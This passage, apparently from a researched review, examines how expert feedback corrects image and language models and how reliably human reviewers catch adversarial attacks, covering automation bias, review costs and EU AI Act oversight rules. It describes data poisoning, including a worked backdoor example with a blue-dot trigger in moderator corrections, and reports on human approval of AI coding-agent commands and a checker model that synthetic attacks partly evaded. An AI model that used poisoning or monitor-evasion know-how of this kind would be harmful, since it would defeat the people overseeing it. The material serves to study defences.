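Here ℓ is the training error on one image, α is the weight of the second term and m is the mask. The sign ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the perturbation d has no effect outside the box. The method is adversarial training confined to the region the expert marked as irrelevant. In the example, a search with a large enough budget would add the tag to an untagged scan and change the score.

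Large boxes make the search harder. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that has one relevant input and D irrelevant ones. The irrelevant inputs match the answer perfectly during training, and the relevant one matches it with some noise, of variance 1/K. If developers train on random changes to the irrelevant inputs instead of the worst ones, the irrelevant inputs end up with this share of the total weight:

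$$\frac{D}{D + K}$$

With K = 10, the share is 9% for one irrelevant input but 97% for 300, and a printed tag can easily cover 300 pixels. Searching for the worst change helps, but the search becomes less reliable as the box grows. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining the search with Ross and colleagues' penalty. Across one artificial and three real datasets, the combination's error rate was 20% to 90% lower than that of the best earlier method.

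### DeepFuse

These corrections are useful only if marking the images doesn't take too long. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) interviewed five developers of image models for *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*. The developers said that finding bad saliency maps was exhausting and that fixing the model afterwards was often not feasible. The team then built DeepFuse, a program for doing both.

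DeepFuse groups images by the objects that the model's maps highlight, such as people, bicycles or ties. The user says which objects matter for the task, and DeepFuse sorts the maps into reasonable and unreasonable ones. The user can change how a single image or a whole group is sorted with a click. For each unreasonable map, DeepFuse proposes a better outline, which the user accepts or redraws. Retraining then penalises wrong answers and maps that differ from the outlines.

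Twelve people with experience of building image models tried it on a network that labelled photographs as showing a man or a woman. Sun and colleagues had planted a shortcut by adding a green star to the top left corner of a third of the training photographs of men. In the 500 photographs that participants corrected and the 500 used for the final test, only the women had stars. The original network correctly labelled 74% of photographs without stars, but it mistook most of the women with stars for men.

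| Network | Accuracy | Overlap of map and person (0 to 1) | Reasonable maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 0.12 | 51.8% |
| Retrained without participants' outlines | 79.0% | 0.26 | 79.4% |
| Retrained with them (average of 12) | 82.95% | 0.39 | 89.55% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from retraining alone, and the outlines added about four percentage points. All 12 corrected networks beat the one without outlines, but because only one network was trained without them, the comparison does not show how much its score might vary between training runs.

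The test also doesn't rule out that the retrained networks learned the reverse shortcut, that a star means a woman. Both did better than the original had done on photographs without stars, but only women had stars in the test, so a network using the reverse shortcut would also have scored well. Putting stars on both sexes would have ruled this out. The better maps are some evidence against it, although the training rewarded good maps directly.

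Participants spent 12 to 47 minutes on the corrections, with an average of about 25. That is roughly three seconds per photograph, which would hardly be possible without the grouping and the proposed outlines. Retraining took at least a few hours. The outlines came from a detector that recognises 80 kinds of everyday objects, so a hospital would need a different detector, and its radiologists might have to draw far more outlines by hand.

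### Edited counterexamples

Boxes are useful only for errors tied to a specific part of the picture. A model may rely on an object's size, the colour of the whole picture or something that is missing, and a saliency map shows none of these clearly.

Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, with a model that classified follicles, the small sacs in which egg cells develop, in images of rat tissue. A pathologist tells a primordial follicle from a growing one by the layers of cells around it. The model's maps neither highlighted those layers nor showed what the model was using.

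The team therefore asked what change to an image would change the model's answer. A computer can search for such a change pixel by pixel, as an attacker does, but the result would often look just like the original. Bender and colleagues instead searched with an image generator, which restricts the changes to realistic ones. To change the model's answer from primordial to growing, the search made the follicle bigger but added no cell layers, which showed that the model had been relying on size.

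An expert who compares the original and edited images only has to decide whether the feature that defines the category has changed. If it has, the edited image gets the new label. If not, it keeps the old one. For the X-ray model, the search might erase the hospital tag from a scan of a patient with pneumonia. The lungs are the same, so the radiologist keeps the pneumonia label, and the scan without a tag is added to the training data. If every pneumonia scan in the collection carries a tag, relabelling the existing scans could not supply such an example.

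Bender and colleagues made three rounds of 100 judgements each themselves, after which the edits changed the cell layers instead of the size. They could not measure the gain in accuracy because they had no set of follicle images free of the size shortcut.

Bender and colleagues tested their method on the task of recognising blond hair in photographs of faces. The planted shortcut was a copyright tag, a change in brightness or a colour cast. With the strongest shortcuts, accuracy on balanced test photographs fell to as low as 50%, the level of guessing. The corrections brought it much closer to the 91% achieved by a model trained on balanced data. But that same model, rather than a person, gave most of the feedback. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that developers who had such a model would use it directly, so it only simulates a very consistent expert.

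The simulated expert judged 500 edits per round, for up to five rounds, or 12 with the strongest shortcut. At five seconds each, the 6,000 judgements in 12 rounds would take a person more than eight hours. A person might also make more mistakes, because Bender and colleagues found it hard to see what some of the edits had changed. But in one comparison with a brightness shortcut, feedback from a person and feedback from the simulated expert gave similar results.

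To decide when to stop, the team used the share of edits that the teacher accepts:

$$\text{feedback accuracy} = \frac{N_{\text{accepted}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

In the experiments, this share rose and fell with accuracy on balanced photographs, whereas ordinary validation accuracy did not. The share depends entirely on the teacher's judgement, so a teacher who makes the same mistake as the model would approve a bad model.

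*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) builds directly on this method, replacing its search with one that makes smaller and more varied edits. In one example, the search edits a photograph of a blond woman so that the model no longer detects blond hair, and the result is a blond man. This shows that the model has been using sex as a clue to hair colour. The new picture, still labelled "blond", is then a useful addition to data with few blond men. Bender and colleagues report better results than competing methods on five datasets, including tissue slides from several hospitals, with the largest gains where data were scarce and the shortcut was strong. They still consider human teachers impractical when an experiment needs feedback on thousands of images.

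### One judgement for many cases

Experts can save time by judging groups of similar errors. The 2023 version of counterfactual knowledge distillation can do this with a map of the edits. For each image, the computer subtracts the generator's internal description of the original from that of the edited version:

$$\Delta z = z(x') - z(x)$$

Edits that make the same kind of change produce similar differences, whatever the original picture shows. The computer arranges these differences on a flat map, with similar ones close together. If 400 of 500 edits erase a hospital tag, they should form a cluster, and the radiologist can reject all 400 by drawing one box around it. In the comparison with the brightness shortcut, this approach also did about as well as judging edits individually.

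The saving depends on every image in a cluster needing the same label. If 40 of those 400 edits also changed the lungs, rejecting the whole cluster with one click would mislabel those 40 scans. The expert should at least open a few images from different parts of a cluster before rejecting it.

One mask can also cover many cases. If a scanner always prints its tag in the same place, a developer can copy the mask to every scan from that machine. Ross and colleagues also trained several models in turn, penalising each for sensitivity to the pixels that most influenced the earlier ones. An expert then only has to choose the model that uses the most sensible features. On the digits with grey squares, the second model recovered normal accuracy without anyone marking the squares. This works only if the data support another accurate rule and the expert can recognise it.

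### Correcting a concept during the decision

Some corrections take effect without retraining. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a network into two parts. The first estimates features that people have names for, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and the second computes the answer from those estimates alone. An expert who disagrees with an estimate can change it and see the new answer at once.

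Suppose that a chest model computes its score for pneumonia as

$$s = 2c_1 + 1.5c_2 - 2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

where c₁ is the estimated probability of a cloudy patch and c₂ that of fluid around the lung. If c₁ is 0.9 and c₂ is 0.8, the probability of pneumonia is 73%. A radiologist who sees no cloudy patch sets c₁ to 0, and the probability falls to 31%.

Koh and colleagues found that such corrections improved accuracy considerably on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. They simulated the expert by inserting the recorded true values, so they measured the gains from a reviewer who makes no mistakes. The correction does not change the network's weights, so the model will misread the next similar scan unless the developers train it on the corrected value.

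A list of concepts does not prevent shortcuts either. The first part of the network may estimate "cloudy patch" from the hospital tag. The radiologist can correct the estimate by looking at the lungs, but the list does not show what caused the error.

### People who write inputs to fool the model

Experts can also look for a model's errors before an attacker does. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) classes methods with a human in the loop as a form of adversarial training for language models. In these methods, people write or check the difficult examples that an algorithm would otherwise generate.

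*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2020) is a well-known collection of this kind. The task is to decide whether a statement follows from a short passage, contradicts it or does neither. A worker received a passage and one of these three answers, and tried to write a statement that matched the answer but that the model would get wrong. If the model failed, other people checked that the statement matched the answer, because a mislabelled statement would also seem to fool the model. The researchers ran three rounds, each against a stronger model. Training on the collected statements improved accuracy on several existing tests of the same skill.

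The benefit does not always carry over to other inputs. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned workers to write questions either in the ordinary way or with the aim of fooling a model. Models trained on questions meant to fool a model usually did better on other collections of that kind, but worse on a varied set of questions from other sources. People who try to fool one model may write many questions that exploit its weaknesses and few of any other kind.

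In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how much such training slows an attacker. Their model had to reject continuations of a story in which someone gets hurt. Contractors wrote passages that the model wrongly accepted, the team retrained it on them, and the contractors attacked the new model. Before the training, contractors needed 20 minutes on average to find such a passage, or 13 with a program that suggested changes. Afterwards they needed 44 and 26 minutes. The training did not worsen the model's performance on ordinary passages. It roughly doubled the time an attack took, but someone using the program could still find about 18 such passages in an eight-hour day.

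### Accidental cues and deliberate attacks

Any claim of protection needs a test like the contractors' second attempt, in which they attacked the corrected model itself. In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) call attacks that exploit knowledge of a defence "reactive", and note that they have defeated many defences designed without a particular attacker in mind.

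Researchers have mostly used easier tests for corrections based on explanations. Ross and colleagues only suggested that their penalty might later be applied to adversarial examples. Four DeepFuse participants with experience of attacks and defences thought the approach could make models more robust, but Sun and colleagues did not attack the corrected networks. The 2023 experiments with edited counterexamples did not include an attack either. In all these cases, the researchers measured whether the model had stopped relying on a particular cue.

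Once the X-ray model ignores the hospital tag, an attacker also can't change a diagnosis by pasting one on. But the box around the tag doesn't limit how the model responds to the lungs, which should affect its answer. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can leave the corner alone and change every pixel of the lungs.

An experiment without human feedback shows that a better-placed saliency map may achieve little. In *Explainability-Driven Defense*, a 2025 conference paper, Wang, Uddin and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find the important parts of each training picture, blurred the rest and retrained a network on the results. They then attacked it with a standard step-by-step search. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to about 10% for most attack budgets, but a network that gave every picture the same answer would also score 10%, because the dataset has ten equally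 common categories. On 100 categories, the retrained network scored about 1%, also the level of guessing. The search was not adapted to the defence, so a better attack could only lower these figures. Adversarial training protects models far better on CIFAR-10.

An attacker who adapts to expert feedback would also target the explanation. If the attacker changes the diagnosis but keeps the saliency map on the lungs, the radiologist can still correct the label but has no misplaced highlight to draw a box around, so the correction does no more than an ordinary new label would.

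Developers hardly need an expert's labels for small perturbations. They can assume that the true category has not changed, and adversarial training can produce as many labelled examples as their computing power allows. Expert judgement is more useful when a change is large enough to raise doubt about the label, as with the pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues classed as invalid. An expert could relabel such pictures or keep them out of the training data.

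### Mistaken and malicious corrections

Bender and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that their method should tolerate wrong feedback about as well as ordinary training tolerates wrong labels. That is plausible for scattered slips. If three reviewers each make independent mistakes on 10% of images, a majority vote is wrong on only

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

However, an altered image can mislead all three in the same way, as some of Bartoldson and colleagues' images misled most of their viewers. Training on the resulting labels would teach the next model the attacker's answer, and the vote would make those labels look more reliable than they are.

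A misplaced box can also do harm. Half of the DeepFuse participants said that deciding which parts of an image a model should use was partly subjective. If a radiologist boxes the edge of the lung as irrelevant, training discourages the model from using the area where a collapsed lung shows. Ross and colleagues chose to penalise use of the boxed pixels rather than ban it, partly because human marks are imprecise. With a penalty, the model can still use a boxed area if the signal there is strong enough.

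Even an accurate criticism can lead to a poor correction. Ross and colleagues describe a model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in patients with pneumonia, because hospitals had given those patients better care. A doctor would rightly object to this rule. But if the developers respond by making the model ignore asthma, the model can no longer take into account that these patients are in greater danger.

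Some people have reason to give false feedback. In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data. Miller and colleagues describe an early attack on email filters that needed no access to the filter. The attacker used a blacklisted address to send messages full of ordinary words. The filter automatically treated them as spam, learned from them, and became worse at recognising legitimate mail. A moderation system that retrains on user reports is vulnerable to a similar attack.

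Developers can test each batch of corrections before accepting it by training one model with the batch and one without, then comparing the two on trusted examples. Miller and colleagues note that this can expose poisoning that lowers general accuracy, provided the developers have examples they know to be clean.

A backdoor is harder to catch, because it changes the answer only when a chosen pattern is present. Suppose a dishonest moderator supplies 25 of the 500 corrections in a batch, all of them harmful pictures with a small blue dot, marked as harmless. No other pictures in the batch have the dot, so the model may learn that a blue dot means harmless. The trusted pictures contain no dots, so the model's accuracy on them hardly changes. If the developers record who made each correction, they can at least remove the moderator's corrections and retrain the model once somebody finds the dot.

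## What expert review costs and how far it can be relied on

An expert stops an attack only if the case reaches them and they notice that the model's answer is wrong. Either step can fail, so expert review may protect a system much less than the expert's skill suggests. Review also takes many hours of skilled work.

### From one expert to the whole system

Let a be the probability that an attack fools the model, r the share of fooled cases that reach an expert, and m the share of those in which the expert misses the error. An attack that fools the model succeeds if no expert sees the case, which has probability 1 − r, or if an expert sees it and misses the error, which has probability rm. The overall probability of success is therefore

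$$P = a(1 - r + rm)$$

With the illustrative values a = 0.69, r = 0.2 and m = 0.5, the attack succeeds with probability 0.62, so review stops only one in ten of the attacks that fool the model. If the same expert reviewed every attack that fooled the model, the probability would fall to 0.35. In the table, a stays at 0.69 while r and m vary.

| Fooled cases that reach an expert | Expert misses none | Expert misses half | Expert misses 80% |
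|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

An expert who never makes a mistake but sees only a fifth of the cases in which a model is fooled will catch 20% of them, the same share as an expert who sees every case and misses 80%.

Developers have to measure m on cases that fooled the model, because people may find those harder than other cases. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, human error was an estimated 10% across all the altered photographs, but about 36% on those that fooled the model, which made up 26% of the total. A developer who assumed that people's errors were independent of the model's would use the 10% figure and expect about 3% of attacks to succeed when an expert reviews every case. Using 36% instead raises the expected success rate to about 9.5%, and it would be higher still for changes designed to mislead people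 too.

Raising r by sending more cases to the same experts can also raise m, either because they have less time for each case or because real errors become rarer among the cases they see.

### Expert hours

Suppose that a system handles 10,000 cases a day and that an expert needs two minutes for each. Reviewing 20% of them takes

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 0.2 \times 2}{60} \approx 67 \text{ hours a day}$$

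If each expert can review for six hours a day, the system needs 11 experts every day, including weekends. Reviewing everything would take 333 hours a day and 56 experts.

These hours depend on the share of all cases that experts review, whereas r is the share of fooled cases that they review. The two shares are equal if the router chooses no better than chance. Suppose that ten of the day's cases are attacks and that a and m are 0.69 and 0.5 as before. Reviewing a random 20% of cases then stops 0.69 attacks a day on average, or about 97 hours of review per attack stopped. A router that also selects 2,000 cases, but includes 60% of the fooled ones, stops about 2.1 attacks a day, or 32 hours each. But if the attacks make the model look confident, the router may do worse than a random sample.

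Research on defences has paid little attention to the costs of expert review. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2025) summarises about 370 papers published up to mid-2022. Only a minority of them involved people, and those tended to disregard the difficulties people face in practice.

*Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* cites a study in which the number of images per full-time radiologist rose by 399% between 2009 and 2022. If working hours stayed the same, radiologists would have had about a fifth as much time per image. Time per patient probably fell less, because each scan now produces more images. The article also cites projections that CT use and the supply of radiologists will both grow by about 25% by 2055, so radiologists are unlikely to gain much spare time to check a model's work.

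The time per case varies greatly with the task. Of the radiologists who sorted real mammograms from fake ones, one took about seven seconds per scan and another about 19, but they answered a single question and wrote no report. At those speeds, 2,000 cases would take about four to 11 hours instead of 67.

False alarms can take up much of the review time even without an attacker. *ESR Essentials*, a guide from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, describes a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans made for other reasons. It finds 94% of the clots and correctly clears 95% of the scans without one. If 3% of patients have a clot, 63% of its alarms are false. On 10,000 scans, it would raise about 767 alarms. If each took two minutes to review, radiologists would spend 16 of the 26 hours on false alarms.

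### Experts who see wrong advice

An expert who reviews a case that fooled the model usually sees the model's wrong answer, and automation bias makes the expert more likely to accept it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. With each scan they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the product did not exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

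| Readers | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If experts missed attacked cases at these rates, m would be about 0.80, 0.75 and 0.55. An attack that fools the model 69% of the time would then succeed 55%, 52% or 38% of the time, even if an expert reviewed every case.

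The drop in accuracy probably overstates the harm from wrong advice, because it is measured against readers who had seen the right answer rather than unaided readers. A rating one step off on the scale can also be a smaller mistake than a missed cancer. But a product in real use should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, which might make readers trust it even more.

Warning people about a system may not be enough to protect them. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another 2026 review, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including some experts, followed wrong advice even when they had heard that the system was unreliable. In pathology, a model improved readers' performance overall but led them to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases.

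Experience helped more in a 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel, on 20 brain scans, once with an AI system's marks and once without. On some scans the system had marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without the marks and 23.3% with them. Among moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%.

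Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings, so the result is weak evidence that very experienced readers are immune. A false mark also shows the reader where to look, so an expert can examine the spot and dismiss it. If an attack hides disease, there is no mark to check, and the reader has to find the disease without help.

### Errors that are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching for targets missed 7% of them when half of the cases contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

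Psychologists separate two possible causes. As with the fake mammograms, H is the share of targets a person reports and F the share of false alarms. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, and

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The value d′ measures how well a person tells targets from everything else, and c measures how much evidence they need before they report one. Take someone who misses 7% of targets, and assume they raise false alarms on 5% of other cases. If their misses rise to 30% while d′ stays the same, their false alarms fall to about 0.5%. Among 1,000 cases with ten targets, their total mistakes fall from about 50 to about eight, but missed targets rise from 0.7 to 3. This caution is sensible if all mistakes are equally harmful, but dangerous if the targets are attacks.

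In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, c (reluctance to report a target) rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while d′ (ability to tell targets from non-targets) did not change reliably. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies, which can be a sign that researchers published only striking results.

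The shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether it was right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that "nothing there" was correct. Reviewers at work seldom get immediate feedback, so Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. In some sorting experiments without feedback, people did the reverse and widened a category as examples of it became rarer. A content moderator who rarely sees a truly harmful picture might therefore start to flag mild ones.

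A good router may lower m as well as raise r, because it makes real errors more common among the cases an expert sees. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that sorting scans by risk may change how readily radiologists flag an abnormality, without their being aware of it. But attacks may stay rare even after sorting. In the example with ten attacks a day, the better router delivers about four fooled cases among 2,000, or 0.2%, which is below the 2% to 5% used for rare targets in most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined.

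### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents are models that carry out tasks, for example by running commands and changing files. Many ask a person to approve each action, which turns ordinary users into reviewers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97% of these requests. Most were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted, so they object much more readily to a plan than to a single action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention.

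To measure how much people miss, the company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a request changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker, itself a model, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

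The testers and the checker also tended to miss the same commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands the checker missed, or about 5%. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's. Adding the testers' refusals to the checker's would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make the checker the default, so independent replication would be valuable. The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that was not theirs, and people may be more careful with their own projects. Nobody had designed the dangerous commands to fool the checker. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks, the checker missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes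 to live systems themselves.

### Teams compared with the better of the two

A reviewer who does better with a model's help may still do worse than the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, compared people working alone, AI systems working alone and the two together across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

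| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

In one study, an AI system working alone was right 73% of the time both at recognising birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People recognised birds with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with the system's help. They spotted fake reviews with 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with help, still below the system's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system.

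In the experiments, teams of people and models did well when the model was the weaker partner, as it is under attack. However, the experiments were not designed to study attacks, and a reviewer cannot tell in advance which cases someone has altered. If the model is usually better than the reviewer, the reviewer has good reason to trust it and will tend to do so on altered cases too.

Review may also lower accuracy on ordinary cases. Suppose that it costs four percentage points there, as with the hotel reviews, but gains 30 points on attacked cases, which is an assumed figure. If p is the share of attacked cases, review raises overall accuracy only if

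$$30p > 4(1 - p), \qquad \text{so} \quad p > \frac{4}{34} \approx 12\%$$

When one case in 1,000 is an attack, this kind of review is worthwhile only if an error on an attacked case does more than about 133 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

The results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular system. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the parts of a task between person and machine in advance. They showed a small average gain over the better of the two working alone, but this could easily be due to chance.

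### What remedies cost and achieve

The table compares four remedies for a team that reviews 2,000 cases a day in 67 hours.

| Remedy | Extra expert time a day | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader on every case | 67 hours | Conflicting results for rare targets |
| Expert answers before seeing the model's answer | Little, if the expert would study each case fully anyway | Unclear; some readers still switched because they trusted the AI |
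| One planted test case for every three real cases | 22 hours | Missed targets fell from 32% to 24% in a search for letters |
| Limit on cases per session | None, but more people must share the work | Indirect: refusals of dangerous commands fell from 17% to 5% in long sessions |

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note that one experiment found fewer missed rare targets with two readers, while another found no such benefit. They also warn that a second reader may be too expensive in practice. If two readers each missed half of the fooled cases, and their mistakes were unrelated, a quarter of the cases would get past both. With 20% of fooled cases under review, adding the second reader would lower the attack's chance of success only from 0.62 to 0.59.

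The same 67 hours could pay for reviewing 2,000 other cases. If those cases are equally likely to contain a fooled answer, r rises to 0.4 and the attack's chance falls to 0.55. In general, the reductions are

$$\text{second reading: } a\,r\,m(1 - m) \qquad \text{new cases: } a\,r(1 - m)$$

Since m is less than 1, reading new cases is a better use of the time than a second reading, unless the router has already picked out most of the fooled cases, so that the remaining cases are less than m times as likely to be fooled as the ones it picked.

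Experts who answer before seeing the model's output give a judgement that the model has not influenced, and disagreements can then go to another person. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reconsidered after seeing an AI system's output. When they changed a rating, they about equally often said that the system had pointed out something they had overlooked, that they trusted it more than themselves, or that the reason was something else or unclear. When only their confidence changed, trust in the system was the main reason. Answering first therefore doesn't remove automation bias if the expert may change the answer afterwards, so the review process should at least keep the original answer.

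Airports already use planted test cases. Many countries require software that adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener immediately if they find it. Screeners whose monthly results are too low must take further training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted cases also help people find real targets. In one experiment, 32 students searched displays of 24 letters for a rare T or O, with and without extra displays that always contained a target. The extra displays raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that the extra displays led students to look first at letters that resembled the target they had met most often in those displays. The students did not search more thoroughly, since they looked at about 17 letters per empty display either way.

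Planted cases may therefore do little against a new kind of attack. In another of the experiments, with 160 students, people became no better at finding a target that never appeared in the planted displays. If a hospital planted scans from known attacks, its radiologists might get better at spotting only those attacks. Planted cases can also be used to estimate m, the miss rate. With 100 planted cases and a miss rate near 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points.

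False feedback is another way to make people report more targets. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found more rare targets after experimenters falsely told them they had missed some. In a mammography task, however, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. Experts who discovered the deception might also stop trusting genuine feedback.

Limiting how many cases experts review may help more than it seems. For a given attack, the protection from review depends on r(1 − m), the share of fooled cases that experts both see and catch. Halving the number of reviews can halve r, so it helps only if experts then catch more than twice as large a share of the fooled cases they see. Anthropic's testers refused over three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as after 50 requests, and an improvement that large would be enough to make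 up for halving r. But the company did not test a limit, and testers who had answered many requests may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Developers can also reduce the number of decisions people have to make by running an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. The agent then needs fewer approvals because it can do less damage. But according to Anthropic, sandboxes require upkeep because someone has to configure each new capability.

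### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those for hiring and credit assessment and some that are part of a medical device. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

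The article requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. The chest X-ray results suggest that awareness alone may not prevent it. The article sets no limit on how many errors overseers may miss or how many cases one person may handle.

The EU AI Act requires a second reviewer only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers it disproportionate.

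A separate article, as it appeared on the European Commission's *Article 15* page in April 2026, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their output. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and data poisoning. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article sets no minimum accuracy under attack. Instead, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks.

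These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, the amending text on EUR-Lex sets the date at 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
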